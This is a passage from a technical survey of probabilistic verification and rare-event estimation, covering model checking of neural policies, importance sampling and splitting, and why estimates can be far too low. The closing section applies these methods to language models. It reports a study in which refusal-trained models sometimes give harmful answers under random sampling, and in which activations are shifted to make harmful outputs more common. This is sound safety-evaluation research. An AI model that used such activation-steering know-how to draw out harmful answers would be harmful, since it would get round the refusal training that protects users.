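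Tessa stores the current probabilities in a tensor, which is an array with any number of dimensions. For two machines with nine levels each, the tensor is a 9 × 9 table with one probability for each combination of levels. Tessa avoids building the full transition matrix, which would be 81 × 81, by translating the model's rules into a program that computes each step's table from the previous one. At each step, the program removes the probability that has reached unsafe states from the table and adds it to a running total.

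Graphics processors are very fast at this kind of arithmetic. Li and colleagues tested Tessa on three families of models: queues, factories that may go on strike, and a protocol for electing a leader among processors in a ring. On the hardest version of each that any other tool could solve, Tessa was more than 100 times as fast as the next fastest tool. With a limit of 500 steps, it was about 40 times as fast on the queues and more than 300 times as fast on the leader election. Part of the gain comes from hardware, because the other tools ran on an ordinary processor.

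The number of states still grows exponentially with the number of variables, so a hundredfold speedup allows two more variables with ten values each. The graphics card in the tests had 11 gigabytes of memory, enough for one table with nine such variables but not ten. Tessa also requires a step limit, and Storm generally uses memory more efficiently for sparse chains.

### Exploring only part of the chain

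A tool can also build only the part of the chain that runs are likely to visit. It then computes the failure probability twice, counting every unexplored state as safe to get a lower bound and as a failure to get an upper bound. If the gap between the bounds is too wide, the tool explores further. Andriushchenko and colleagues list several tools that work with partial state spaces, including PET, which combines this idea with value iteration, and STAMINA, which can handle models with infinitely many states.

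In the longer ladder from earlier, the unsafe state is at level 20. If a tool explores only the levels below 8 and counts every run that reaches level 8 as a failure, its upper bound on the probability of failure is 1.86 × 10⁻⁷. The lower bound is 0, and the true probability is 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁹. The tool can therefore prove that the probability of failure is below one in a million without exploring the upper 12 levels.

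To prove a bound of 10⁻⁹, the tool must explore enough of the chain that a run leaves the explored part with probability below 10⁻⁹. This may take few states if the policy keeps the system in a small area, or nearly all of them if the environment can move it almost anywhere.

### Grouping states for neural policies

Many neural policies take inputs such as an angle or a speed, which can have infinitely many values. A computer may still be able to check every run from a single starting state. If each action can have two outcomes, for example, there are at most 128 different runs of seven steps. But a useful guarantee covers a whole range of starting states. The usual solution is abstraction, which means grouping similar states into regions and assuming the worst case for where the system is within a region.

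*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) presents such a method, called MOSAIC. Its regions are boxes, for example all states with an angle between 0.1 and 0.2 and a speed between 0 and 0.05. MOSAIC passes these ranges through the network to bound the network's outputs. If the bounds don't determine which action the network takes, MOSAIC cuts the box in half and tries again. For each piece with a known action, it computes a new box that contains every state the system could reach in the next step. It does this separately for each way the action could go wrong. MOSAIC counts any box that touches the unsafe area as a failure.

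The result is an MDP in which the nondeterministic choice is the system's exact state within its region. The maximum failure probability in this MDP is a guaranteed upper bound on the real policy's failure probability.

Bacci and Parker tested MOSAIC on two policies, one that balances a pendulum and one that balances a pole on a moving cart. Each policy was a neural network with three layers of 64 neurons, and each action had a 20% chance of being carried out twice. MOSAIC could handle seven steps. It needed about 225,000 regions after refinement and roughly 50 minutes for the pendulum, and about 75,000 regions and 30 minutes for the cart. For a sizeable part of the starting area, it proved that the pendulum could not fail within seven steps.

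The bounds can be very loose, as the ladder shows. Suppose we group levels 1 and 2, levels 3 and 4, and levels 5 and 6. In the worst case, the system starts every step from the upper level of its group, so a step down leaves it in the same group and it can never reach level 0. The upper bound on the failure probability is therefore 1. With a limit of seven steps, the bound is 0.0016, which is still 16,000 times the true value of 10⁻⁷.

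Splitting groups improves the bound. Separating levels 1 and 2 lowers it from 1 to 0.011, and separating levels 3 and 4 as well lowers it to 1.4 × 10⁻⁴. It reaches 1.86 × 10⁻⁷ only after the last group is split. A bound this small requires fine regions along the whole route to failure, and a realistic model has many such routes.

### Policies that choose at random

MOSAIC requires a network that always takes the same action in the same state. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) extends the approach to networks that sample their actions from a probability distribution. The probability of an action then varies between states in the same region, so the abstraction is an interval MDP, which gives each transition a range of probabilities.

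For example, suppose the repair crew on the ladder hurries with a probability between 0 and 0.3, depending on details that the model leaves out. The probability of moving up is then between 0.10 and 0.13, and the failure probability is at most 1.4 × 10⁻⁶.

To find the ranges, the method encodes the network and the region as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The whole-number variables indicate which neurons are active. A solver then computes bounds on the probability of each action in the region, and the method splits the region if the range is too wide. Regions can be rectangles, octagons or other shapes with flat sides. To save time, the method can also absorb a new region into an earlier one that contains it.

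| Policy and step limit | Regions used | States in the interval MDP | Upper bound | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, 20 steps | Rectangles, with absorption | 7,796 | 0.63 | 30 |
| Bouncing ball, 20 steps | Rectangles | 23,337 | 0.006 | 91 |
| Bouncing ball, 20 steps | Octagons, with absorption | 6,273 | 0 | 33 |
| Cruise control, 7 steps | Coarse rectangles, with absorption | 3,776 | 0.62 | 29 |
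| Cruise control, 7 steps | Finer octagons | 16,899 | 0.031 | 152 |
| Inverted pendulum, 6 steps | Coarse rectangles, with absorption | 14,726 | 0.057 | 71 |

The first three rows cover the same policy and starting area. The policy can't fail within 20 steps, yet one choice of regions gives an upper bound of 63%. A high bound from an abstraction is therefore weak evidence that a policy is dangerous. The step limits in the table were typically the longest that Bacci and Parker could check within three hours.

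### Refining only where it matters

Splitting every region would bring back the state-space explosion, so it helps to know which splits are necessary. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2025) uses apparent failures to decide which regions to split. It defines regions using predicates, which are yes-or-no conditions such as x + y ≤ 1. All states that satisfy the same predicates belong to the same region.

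The method starts with a single predicate, whether the state is unsafe, and computes the maximum failure probability in the abstraction. If this is below the limit, the policy is safe. Otherwise, the method collects paths to failure until their total probability exceeds the limit, and checks whether they could really happen. There are several reasons why they might not:

- The environment may not allow one of the paths.
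- The network may never choose the actions that a path requires.
- Each path may be possible, but only from a different starting state, so their probabilities don't add up for any single start.

In each case, the method adds predicates that separate the states it had wrongly grouped together, then starts again. Because the number of states is finite, this process eventually ends with a correct verdict of safe or unsafe. The method can also find lower and upper bounds on the failure probability by changing the limit step by step.

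Vinzent and colleagues tested it on planning tasks in which a network stacks blocks, slides the tiles of a puzzle or loads packages onto a truck. The networks had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. With 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory for each problem, the method finished 16 of the 32 problems. The lowest upper bound was 0.19, reached in about two hours for a network that handled four blocks. The upper bound was still 1 on many of the unfinished problems.

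General-purpose model checkers did far worse. Vinzent and colleagues ran Storm, PRISM, PET and two others in several configurations, some of which used decision diagrams. Together, the five tools solved only one problem, which took Storm 180 seconds and the new method less than 80.

The comparison put the general-purpose tools at a disadvantage, though. Most of them can't read a neural network, so the researchers rewrote each network as part of the model, neuron by neuron. COOL-MC, which avoids this by running the network separately, was not in the comparison. The 4-gigabyte memory limit also severely restricted tools that store every state.

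### Are the bounds small enough for catastrophes?

The positive bounds from these abstraction experiments are all far above one in a million. The smallest in the table is 0.006, for a policy that can't fail at all. The bounds of 0 are valuable, but they mean the abstraction contains no path to failure, which a method without probabilities could also have proved.

The experiments were not designed to find tiny probabilities. In MOSAIC's tests, the less likely outcome of each action had probability 0.2, so any possible failure within seven steps had a probability of at least 0.2⁷, or 1.28 × 10⁻⁵. The planning networks were unsafe, since the lower bounds show that each fails with a probability of at least 10% in the worst case. Whether abstraction could prove a bound of 10⁻⁹ for a very safe policy is therefore still unknown, but the ladder suggests that proving one would take many more regions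 than proving a bound of 10⁻².

Very small bounds are feasible today for models with a finite list of states, when the policy's situation fits into a few variables with a few values each. The probability for the best platelet policy, for example, is 3.14 × 10⁻¹⁰. Such bounds are not feasible for a policy that reads camera images, unless someone first replaces each image with a short description, because a greyscale image of only 64 by 64 pixels has about 10⁹⁸⁶⁴ possible values.

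### Language-model output as a tree

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The possible texts therefore form a tree, which is a Markov chain whose states are the texts written so far. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 3.4 × 10²² possible texts of five tokens.

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents LLMChecker, a tool that checks a small part of this tree. At each step it keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a fixed number or until their total probability reaches a threshold. All other tokens lead to a single end state, which the tool doesn't explore. A separate program scores each text, for example by counting male and female terms, and Storm computes the probability of reaching a text with a given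 score.

In one test, the language model Mistral-7B continued the sentence "The player won because" by five tokens. LLMChecker kept up to 15 tokens per step, with a threshold of 80%. The chain had about 255,000 states and took over 13 hours to build and check. The text leaned towards male terms with probability 0.0365 and towards female terms with probability 0.003. In another test, the probability of continuing the opening of the novel *Lolita* almost word for word was 0.06 for Gemma-2B and 0.33 for the larger Gemma-7B.

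These probabilities are exact for the reduced tree, but only lower bounds for the language model. Even if 15 tokens are always enough to reach the 80% threshold, the tree is only guaranteed to cover 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the probability of all five-token texts. The behaviour in question could occur in any share of the other 67%. The longest texts had ten tokens and a threshold of 60%, which guarantees coverage of only 0.6%.

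Gross and colleagues also measured the effect of the cut directly, using texts of two tokens and a threshold of 90%. The probability of male terms was 0.005 with up to 32,000 tokens per step and 0.004 with up to nine. The lower limit reduced the tree from 9,637 states to 499, but missed about a fifth of the probability of male terms. Such omissions are a serious problem for rare failures, which probably begin with an unlikely token. To leave out less than one in a million of the probability over five tokens, the tool could drop only about two in ten million at each step.

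Each result also applies to only one starting text. Replacing "player" with "athlete" or "champ" made male terms much more likely than replacing it with "contestant" or "jock".

A language model is much easier to check when it acts as the policy in a small environment, as in the fuel example near the beginning, because it gives one answer per state and the environment determines the size of the chain. But if its answer depends on the whole conversation, every different conversation is a different state.

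### Exhaustive and statistical tools on the same problems

Since 2019, the developers of these tools have compared them in a friendly competition called QComp. The first two rounds used the same 100 benchmark problems. *On Correctness, Precision, and Performance in Quantitative Verification* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues) reports on the second round, in 2020, which examined how much stronger guarantees slow the tools down. The nine tools offered guarantees ranging from exact results, given as fractions, to statistical confidence statements.

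The 2023 round included ten problems about rare events, mostly in queues, chemical reactions and systems with redundant parts. The table shows some of Andriushchenko and colleagues' results for three tools. DFTRES uses importance sampling and modes uses importance splitting, and both report 95% confidence intervals after ten minutes. Ragtimer builds part of the state space and reports a guaranteed lower bound. A dash means the tool has no result for that problem.

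| Problem | Reference value | DFTRES | modes | Ragtimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queue fills up before it empties | 9.23 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ ± 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ ± 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | – |
| Same queue fills up within a time limit | 9.00 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ ± 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁸ ± 4 × 10⁻⁹ | – |
| Two chemical reactions | 3.06 × 10⁻⁷ | – | 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ ± 5 × 10⁻⁹ | at least 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Six chemical reactions | 1.70 × 10⁻⁷ | – | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ ± 1 × 10⁻⁸ | at least 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

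No tool that explores the complete state space took part in this category. But eight of the ten reference values were exact apart from rounding. They came from earlier publications or from computations with more time, memory and processing power than the competition allowed. For most of these problems, then, an exact answer was possible but took a lot of computation, while simulation gave a good estimate within minutes.

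Ragtimer's lower bounds are valid in both cases, but the one for six reactions is too low by a factor of 60 billion. Even a lower bound close to the true value can't show that a system is safe.

The second row is more worrying because DFTRES, the most precise tool in the first row, gave an estimate eight times too low for a different question about the same queue, and its confidence interval excluded the true value. Running it for 30 minutes instead of ten hardly changed the result. A user who had also run modes would have noticed the disagreement, but the output of DFTRES alone gave no sign of an error.

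## Why rare-event estimates can be far too low

Even a tool without bugs can produce an estimate like the one DFTRES gave for the queue, which was eight times too low but had a narrow confidence interval. This can happen whenever the proposal gives too little probability to some of the ways the system can fail, a problem called under-coverage of failures. The simulation then rarely produces those failures, and the reported error doesn't reflect them either, because the analyst calculates it from the same runs.

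### A hidden route on the ladder

Suppose the ladder has a second route to failure. At the start of each run, a fault occurs with probability one in a million and takes the run straight from level 1 to level 8. Otherwise the run continues as before. The failure probability is now

10⁻⁶ + (1 − 10⁻⁶) · 1.86 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 1.19 × 10⁻⁶.

An analyst who doesn't know about the fault swaps the ladder's two probabilities, as before, and leaves the rest of the simulator unchanged. The fault still occurs in one run in a million, so it does not appear in 99% of analyses with 10,000 runs. In those analyses, about 8,900 runs fail, all by climbing, and each has weight 9⁻⁷. The estimate is 1.86 × 10⁻⁷ with a relative standard error of about 0.35%, but the true probability is 6.4 times the estimate.

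The earlier argument that the failure probability can't exceed 9⁻⁷ no longer works either. It requires every failing run to have weight 9⁻⁷, but a run with the fault has weight 1 because the fault is equally likely under both distributions.

More runs make the reported error smaller long before they make the fault likely to appear.

| Runs | Chance that the fault never appears | Relative standard error reported in that case |
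|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99% | 0.35% |
| 100,000 | 90% | 0.11% |
| 1 million | 37% | 0.035% |
| 10 million | 0.005% | 0.011% |

If the model contains the fault, a model checker finds it immediately, however improbable it is, and returns a probability of 1.19 × 10⁻⁶. If the model omits the fault, the checker returns 1.86 × 10⁻⁷, and the hand-checked certificate still proves a bound of 2.09 × 10⁻⁷, which is correct for the model but wrong for the system.

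Ordinary simulation gives a much weaker but valid result. If 10,000 runs all end safely, the upper bound at 95% confidence is 3 × 10⁻⁴, far above the true probability.

### Right on average, but usually too low

The importance-sampling estimate is still unbiased, since the proposal gives the fault a positive probability. In the 1% of analyses where the fault appears, it usually appears once. That single run adds 1/10,000 to the estimate, which becomes about 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, or 84 times too high. The average over all analyses is correct:

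0.99 · 1.86 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.01 · 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 1.19 × 10⁻⁶.

No single analysis gives a result close to this average. The true relative standard error with 10,000 runs is about 840%, and reducing it to 10% would take 71 million runs. Ordinary simulation needs 84 million, so the proposal has lost almost all of its advantage.

*Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (Choi and Glynn, 2025) gives a general account of what happens with too few runs when failures depend on the average of many independent random inputs. With far too few runs, the estimate is zero. With more runs, it is close to the probability of only those failures that the proposal distribution produces often enough to appear in a sample of that size. Adding runs captures more of the failures, so the estimate rises towards the true value.

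The number of runs needed is roughly e^D, where D is the relative entropy between the perfect proposal Q* and the actual proposal Q. D is the average of ln(Q*/Q) over runs drawn from Q*, so it is large when a failure is common under Q* but very rare under Q.

### Proposals that make some failures rarer

The swapped ladder does not change the fault's probability, but a proposal can make a failure much less likely than it is under the original distribution. If the earlier system, which fails when a standard normal input exceeds 5, also fails when the input is below −5, its failure probability doubles to 5.73 × 10⁻⁷. An analyst who still shifts the mean to 5 gets an estimate of about 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ from 570 runs, with a relative standard error of 10%, as before. Under this proposal, an input below −5 has probability 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴. If one appeared, its weight would be at least 1.9 × 10¹⁶.

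*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves that, in this kind of example, the estimate is very likely to be close to the probability of the first route alone. As the thresholds rise, the true relative error grows exponentially, while the relative error calculated from the sample very probably grows much more slowly. The error also grows with the number of routes. In *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026), a sampler aimed at one of four symmetric failure regions gave an estimate that settled at a quarter of the true probability, with a small reported error.

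Missing a region is sometimes harmless. If the second threshold were −6 instead of −5, the lower route would account for only 0.3% of failures. But the true relative variance of a single run is about 10²³ with either threshold, so even an analyst who knew it couldn't use it to tell the good estimate from the one that is half the true value.

This is why Bai and colleagues consider variance too strict a standard for a proposal. But they acknowledge that a missed region can matter when it is about as likely as the one the proposal covers, and that it is hard to guarantee that a given number of runs is enough. They call for new diagnostics to detect estimates that are too low.

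### Why diagnostics can miss the problem

The effective sample size is the most common diagnostic for uneven weights. In the 99% of analyses where the fault never appears, all the failing runs have the same weight, so the effective sample size equals the number of failing runs, which is its best possible value. The term c² in the earlier variance formula measures how much the weights of the failing runs differ. On the ladder with the fault, the true value of c² is about 630,000, but the analyst calculates 0 in these analyses.

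*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* demonstrates this with a small artificial example in which the proposal gives too little probability to one side of the failure region. Most batches of samples drawn from the proposal contained nothing from that side, so the c² values calculated from them were far below the true value. The samples with huge weights contribute most to c² but are the least likely to appear, so estimates of c² are least reliable when coverage is worst.

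The same example includes another measure, the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is the average of ln(q/q*) over failing runs drawn from the proposal, where q is the probability of a run given that the proposal fails, and q* is its probability given that the original system fails. Common runs dominate this average, so most batches gave nearly the right value, but calculating it requires the true failure probability. On the ladder, the correct value is ln 6.4, or about 1.85. An analyst who uses the estimate of 1.86 × 10⁻⁷ in place of the true probability gets 0. The researchers train a proposal with a related divergence that doesn't require this probability. It is useful for that, but it can't recover failures that the training never found.

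Stopping a simulation once its observed error is small adds to the problem. Choi and Glynn explain that this error can be temporarily small when there have been enough runs to estimate the common failures but too few to produce the heavily weighted ones. In the ladder example, a rule that stops at a relative standard error of 1% ends the simulation after about 1,250 runs, by which point there is a 1 in 800 chance of having seen the fault.

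### Adaptive methods that lost a failure region

This problem can arise when a method learns its proposal from its own runs. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* describes an existing method that missed one of three failure regions in a system with two normally distributed inputs. Increasing a parameter z moves the regions further from the centre. At z = 4.5, the failure probability is about one in 100,000, and each of the two smaller regions contributes a little under a quarter of it.

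The existing method, an improved version of the cross-entropy method, samples from a mixture of distributions. The researchers ran each method 50 times, with 1,000 samples per round of learning. The table shows the results at z = 4.5.

| Method | Error of the average estimate | Spread of the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Existing method, 3 distributions | 24% | 7% |
| Existing method, 6 distributions | 31% | 32% |
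| New method with a heavy-tailed distribution | 8% | 15% |

In the first row, the clearest example, the 50 estimates agreed well, but their average was wrong by about as much as missing one region would explain. Doubling the number of distributions in the mixture didn't help, because the early samples didn't reach the third region.

The new method starts with a heavy-tailed distribution, which produces extreme inputs much more often, and gradually replaces it with a more concentrated one. It also removes unnecessary parts of the mixture. These changes reduced the error considerably but didn't eliminate it.

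Arief and colleagues found a larger error in an example with two failure regions and probabilities as low as 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴. The cross-entropy method covered only one region. Its estimates were 50% too low, even though the reported relative error was below 1% in the less extreme cases.

### Splitting with a poor importance function

Importance splitting can miss the same failures. On the ladder, the fault takes a run directly from level 1 to level 8, so copying runs that reach level 2 or 3 doesn't make the fault more frequent. Fixed-effort splitting with 1,000 runs per stage misses the fault in 99.9% of analyses and gives a probability estimate of about 1.86 × 10⁻⁷.

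An importance function can also steer simulations away from the most likely failures. Arief and colleagues constructed an example with two normally distributed inputs, each with mean 0. The system fails if the inputs fall in a disc of radius 1 around (0, 5) or a disc of radius 0.5 around (5, 0). The first disc is larger and comes closer to the origin, so it accounts for most of the failure probability.

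The score for closeness to failure is the distance to the edge of the first disc or one hundredth of the distance to the edge of the second, whichever is smaller. A point two units from the second disc therefore scores the same as a point 0.02 units from the first. The samples move towards the second disc and stop covering the first. Splitting and the cross-entropy method both gave estimates that were much too low.

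*Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (2015) includes an example in which failure can happen by two routes. A particle moves randomly in a landscape with two valleys connected by two passes. It starts near the bottom of the first valley, and failure means reaching the second valley before falling back. The probability of this is between about 10⁻¹⁰ and 2 × 10⁻⁹, depending on the temperature.

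The researchers compared three importance functions: distance from the first valley, closeness to the second, and horizontal position. The paper proves that splitting is unbiased with all three. With too few repeats, however, the three confidence intervals didn't overlap, and some estimates looked biased. A few repeats gave extremely large estimates that raised the average. At an even lower temperature, the three results still disagreed after six million repeats.

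*Statistical behavior of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in simple models* (2014) reports a similar dependence on the importance function. A scaled measure of variance stayed close to 1 with the ideal function, however rare the event was. The measure slowly increased as the event became rarer when the function was based on distance in a landscape with three valleys.

Small programming mistakes can also cause a real bias that more repeats will not remove. Adaptive splitting discards the copies that have made the least progress and replaces them with copies of the others. If several are tied for last place, the correct algorithm discards all of them. The 2015 paper tests a version that discards only a fixed number. In a one-dimensional example with a true probability of 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰, that version's average estimate was 1.4 × 10⁻¹², about 86 times too low. Ties are very common when the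 importance function has only a few values, as on the ladder.

### Mixing in the original distribution

The methods for limiting these errors all rely on knowledge that the simulation runs can't provide. In the example with thresholds at 5 and −5, drawing 10% of runs from the original distribution (defensive mixing) rules out weights like 1.9 × 10¹⁶. But an input below −5 still appears only about once in 35 million runs. In the ladder example, mixing doesn't help, because the proposal already produces the fault at its original rate.

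Deliberately covering each route works much better, but only if someone has found all the routes first. An analyst who knows about the fault and raises its probability to 10% needs only about 600 runs for a relative standard error of 10%. In the example with four symmetric regions, a proposal that covered all of them gave estimates within 2% of the true value at every sample size tested.

### Bounds that hold for a finite number of runs

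The empirical Bernstein bound in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* holds for any sample size of at least two. Let Z̄ be the average weighted outcome of N runs, V the sample variance, W the largest possible weight, and β the permitted error probability. Then, with confidence 1 − β,

p ≤ Z̄ + √(2V · ln(2/β)/N) + 7W · ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)).

The last term allows for heavily weighted failures that haven't appeared yet. On the ladder with the fault, the largest weight of a failing run is 1. With 10,000 runs and 95% confidence, the last term is 8.6 × 10⁻⁴ and the other two are tiny. The bound is valid, but it is about 700 times the true probability and almost three times the bound that 10,000 ordinary runs would give if none of them failed.

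The guarantee depends on W. An analyst who believed that every failing run had weight 9⁻⁷ would get an incorrect bound of about 1.88 × 10⁻⁷. Defensive mixing provides a limit that is certain to be correct, but a 10% share means W = 10, which makes the last term ten times larger.

The paper tested its bound on a car that brakes to avoid hitting the car in front. The bound approached the true failure probability at a rate close to 1/N, compared with roughly 1/√N for an ordinary binomial bound. This advantage disappears for extremely rare failures, because when no failures are observed, the ordinary bound is 3/N, which shrinks just as fast.

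*Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence* (2026) offers guarantees that require a limit on the divergence between the proposal and the original distribution, but no limit on the weights. Some of them hold even when the variance is infinite. The limit on the divergence has to come from a mathematical argument, since an estimate from a sample can be much too low.

*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) restricts importance sampling because of this problem. Its method divides the situations a program can face into regions and estimates the probability of each. It allows importance sampling for this step only if every estimate comes with a finite-sample bound that stays valid whenever the analyst stops sampling, so a point estimate or an approximate interval isn't enough.

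### Counting untested inputs as failures

Arief and colleagues avoid the problem by aiming for an upper bound from the start. They first test inputs across the input space and record which ones cause a failure. They assume that failures are monotone, so if an input causes a failure, so does any input at least as extreme in every respect. For example, if a car stops in time at 60 km/h with a reaction delay of one second, it must also stop in time at 50 km/h with a delay of half a second. Each safe test therefore proves that a box of milder inputs is safe.

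Everything outside these boxes counts as a failure, tested or not. Importance sampling then estimates the probability of this enlarged failure region. Because the analyst knows the region's shape, an algorithm can find every point that the proposal needs to cover. The result is an estimate of an upper bound on the failure probability, with a small sampling error.

The boxes create a jagged boundary with many such points. A simulation of a self-driving car following a human driver had 5,644. The researchers trained a neural network to draw a smoother boundary and adjusted it until the area it labelled safe lay entirely inside the boxes. This reduced the number of points to 42 and gave a much tighter bound. In the example where the cross-entropy method was 50% too low, the upper and lower bounds always enclosed the reference value.

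The guarantee depends on the assumption that failures are monotone. The researchers checked this on plots of a few of the 15 inputs in the driving simulation, where it appeared to hold. It would not hold for a camera that fails only when the sun is at one angle, because the angles on both sides are safe. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) explains that when an ordinary estimate misses a region of failures, the set of failures looks smaller than it is.

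### Repeating the analysis

Independent repeats are the simplest check, but they help only if the missing failures appear in at least one of them. If an analyst repeats the 10,000-run analysis of the ladder 100 times, there is a 37% chance that the fault appears in none of the repeats. All 100 estimates are then close to the same wrong value. If the fault appears in one repeat, that estimate is about 540 times as high as the others. An analyst who drops it as an outlier, or reports the median, discards the only evidence of the fault.

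Repeating the estimate with a different proposal or importance function is more informative, because the new runs may not miss the same failures. In the landscape with two valleys, estimates from the three importance functions disagreed, which showed that six million repeats weren't enough, even though each function produced a confidence interval.

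## Estimating rare behaviour of language models

When a language model is the policy, the state is the whole text so far, and nobody can list all the states or work out which sequences of them lead to failure. Model checking covers only the most likely branches of the token tree, so estimates of rare behaviour have to come from simulation.

Chance enters in two places. Users send different prompts, and the model usually draws each token at random, so the same prompt can get different answers. Let P(c) be the probability that a user sends prompt c, and p(c) the probability that the model's answer to c is a failure. The failure probability in use is then

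Σ P(c) · p(c), summed over all prompts c.

Studies of random inputs make the model always choose the most likely token, so p(c), the probability that prompt c leads to a failure, is either 0 or 1. They estimate the share of prompts that cause a failure. Studies of random outputs fix a prompt and estimate its p(c). If every prompt fails once in a million answers, anyone who repeats a question often enough will see a failure, whereas most people never will if one prompt in a million always fails and the rest never do.

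### Random inputs

Work on random inputs starts from Wu and Hilton (2024), *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They draw prompts from a fixed distribution and estimate how often a given token is the model's most likely next token. The event is a single token with no particular safety meaning.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses the same benchmark, which has eight prompt distributions and three small models with one, two and four layers. The reference probabilities, between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, come from running the models on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random prompts. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ comes up about four times in that many prompts, so its reference value has a relative standard error of almost 50%.

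Two of Wu and Hilton's methods apply importance sampling to the prompts. They search for prompts that produce the target token, but for the rarest tokens they often find none and return zero. A third method, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), uses the activation that the model computes from each prompt just before the output layer, which is a list of 512 numbers in these models. QLD splits every activation into a part that favours the target token and a remainder, then combines parts from different prompts, so a thousand prompts give a million artificial activations. The method treats the two parts as independent, which they generally are not, and its estimates for the rarest tokens tend to be too high.

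Parulekar and Liu use adaptive importance splitting on the activations. An activation's score is the target token's lead over the strongest competing token. This score is negative until the target becomes the model's top choice, so the last level is at zero. The small random changes between levels are easier to make with activations than with words, because activations are lists of numbers that can change by tiny amounts.

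The changed activations don't come from real prompts, so the algorithm needs a probability distribution over activations. Parulekar and Liu fit a heavy-tailed one to the activations of ordinary prompts. Splitting then estimates the probability of the event under the fitted distribution, so any mismatch in the tail carries over to the estimate. On one of the eight prompt distributions, this mismatch made some estimates much too low, and running the simulation for longer would not have corrected them.

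### Scoring an estimate of a rare probability

Ranking these methods requires a rule for how bad an error is, and common rules work poorly for tiny probabilities. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura-Saito loss. For a true probability q and an estimate p, it is

q/p − ln(q/p) − 1.

This loss depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so a tenfold error gives the same loss at 10⁻⁵ as at 10⁻⁹. But the loss is infinite when the estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton dealt with this by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in a real application.

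Parulekar and Liu propose a family of losses that stays finite:

q^(α−2) · ∫ (from q to p) (t − q)/(t + ε)^α dt.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite at zero, and α sets how much more the loss penalises underestimates than overestimates. With ε = 0 and α = 2, the formula gives the Itakura-Saito loss. Every member of the family is based on a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster minimises their expected loss by reporting the probability they believe.

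The table shows what three wrong estimates of the ladder's failure probability would cost, with the values of ε from Parulekar and Liu's experiments.

| Loss | Ten times too low | Ten times too high | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, divided by q² | 0.81 | 81 | 1 |
| Squared error of the base-10 logarithm | 1 | 1 | infinite |
| Itakura-Saito | 6.7 | 1.4 | infinite |
| New loss, α = 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 457 |
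| New loss, α = 2 | 6.7 | 1.4 | 560,000 |

Squared error is unsuitable for safety work because it penalizes a cautious overestimate far more than a report that the ladder never fails.

The best method also depended on the choice of loss. With α = 1.5, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. With α = 2, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate. That tendency is useful to a cautious analyst, but QLD's estimates are still not upper bounds.

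### Random prompts for commercial models

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RARETRAP, which needs only the model's answers, whereas methods that use activations need access to its internals. RARETRAP draws a short list of normally distributed numbers and uses a fixed formula, based on the vocabulary of a separate language model, to turn them into a prompt. Because these numbers can be changed gradually, it can use subset simulation to move towards prompts that produce more extreme answers.

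The events are answers that exceed a length limit and answers that repeat themselves too much. The repetition score is 1 − D₂ · D₃ · D₄, where Dₙ is the share of distinct sequences among all sequences of n tokens in the answer. If each share is one half, the score is 0.875. Eshra and colleagues tested ten open-weight models on both behaviours, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only on length. They report that RARETRAP can estimate the probabilities of these events with as few as 200 evaluations.

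Two hundred evaluations can't give a precise estimate of a rare event's probability. If subset simulation uses 100 prompts per stage and keeps the ten most extreme, 200 evaluations cover two stages. For an event with probability 0.01, the relative standard error is then at least 42%, compared with 70% for 200 ordinary random prompts. Anyone can check such an estimate by drawing more prompts from the same distribution, but for much rarer events this soon takes too many prompts to be practical.

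It is also unclear how the probabilities relate to real use, because real users don't write prompts by converting random numbers into tokens. Changing the separate model would change the prompts and the probability. Eshra and colleagues therefore use the results to compare models, not to estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

### Harmful answers to a fixed prompt

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) studies randomly sampled outputs. The researchers sent 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them, four of which have one to eight billion parameters. When Llama-3.1-8B always output the most likely token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. The figures for Olmo-3-7B were 0.3% and 17.9%.

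Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate the probabilities with fewer samples. Their proposal distribution is the original model with its internal activations shifted to make harmful answers more common. They limit the variation in the importance weights by mixing in the original model's token probabilities and by returning to the original model partway through the answer, after which every token's likelihood ratio is 1.

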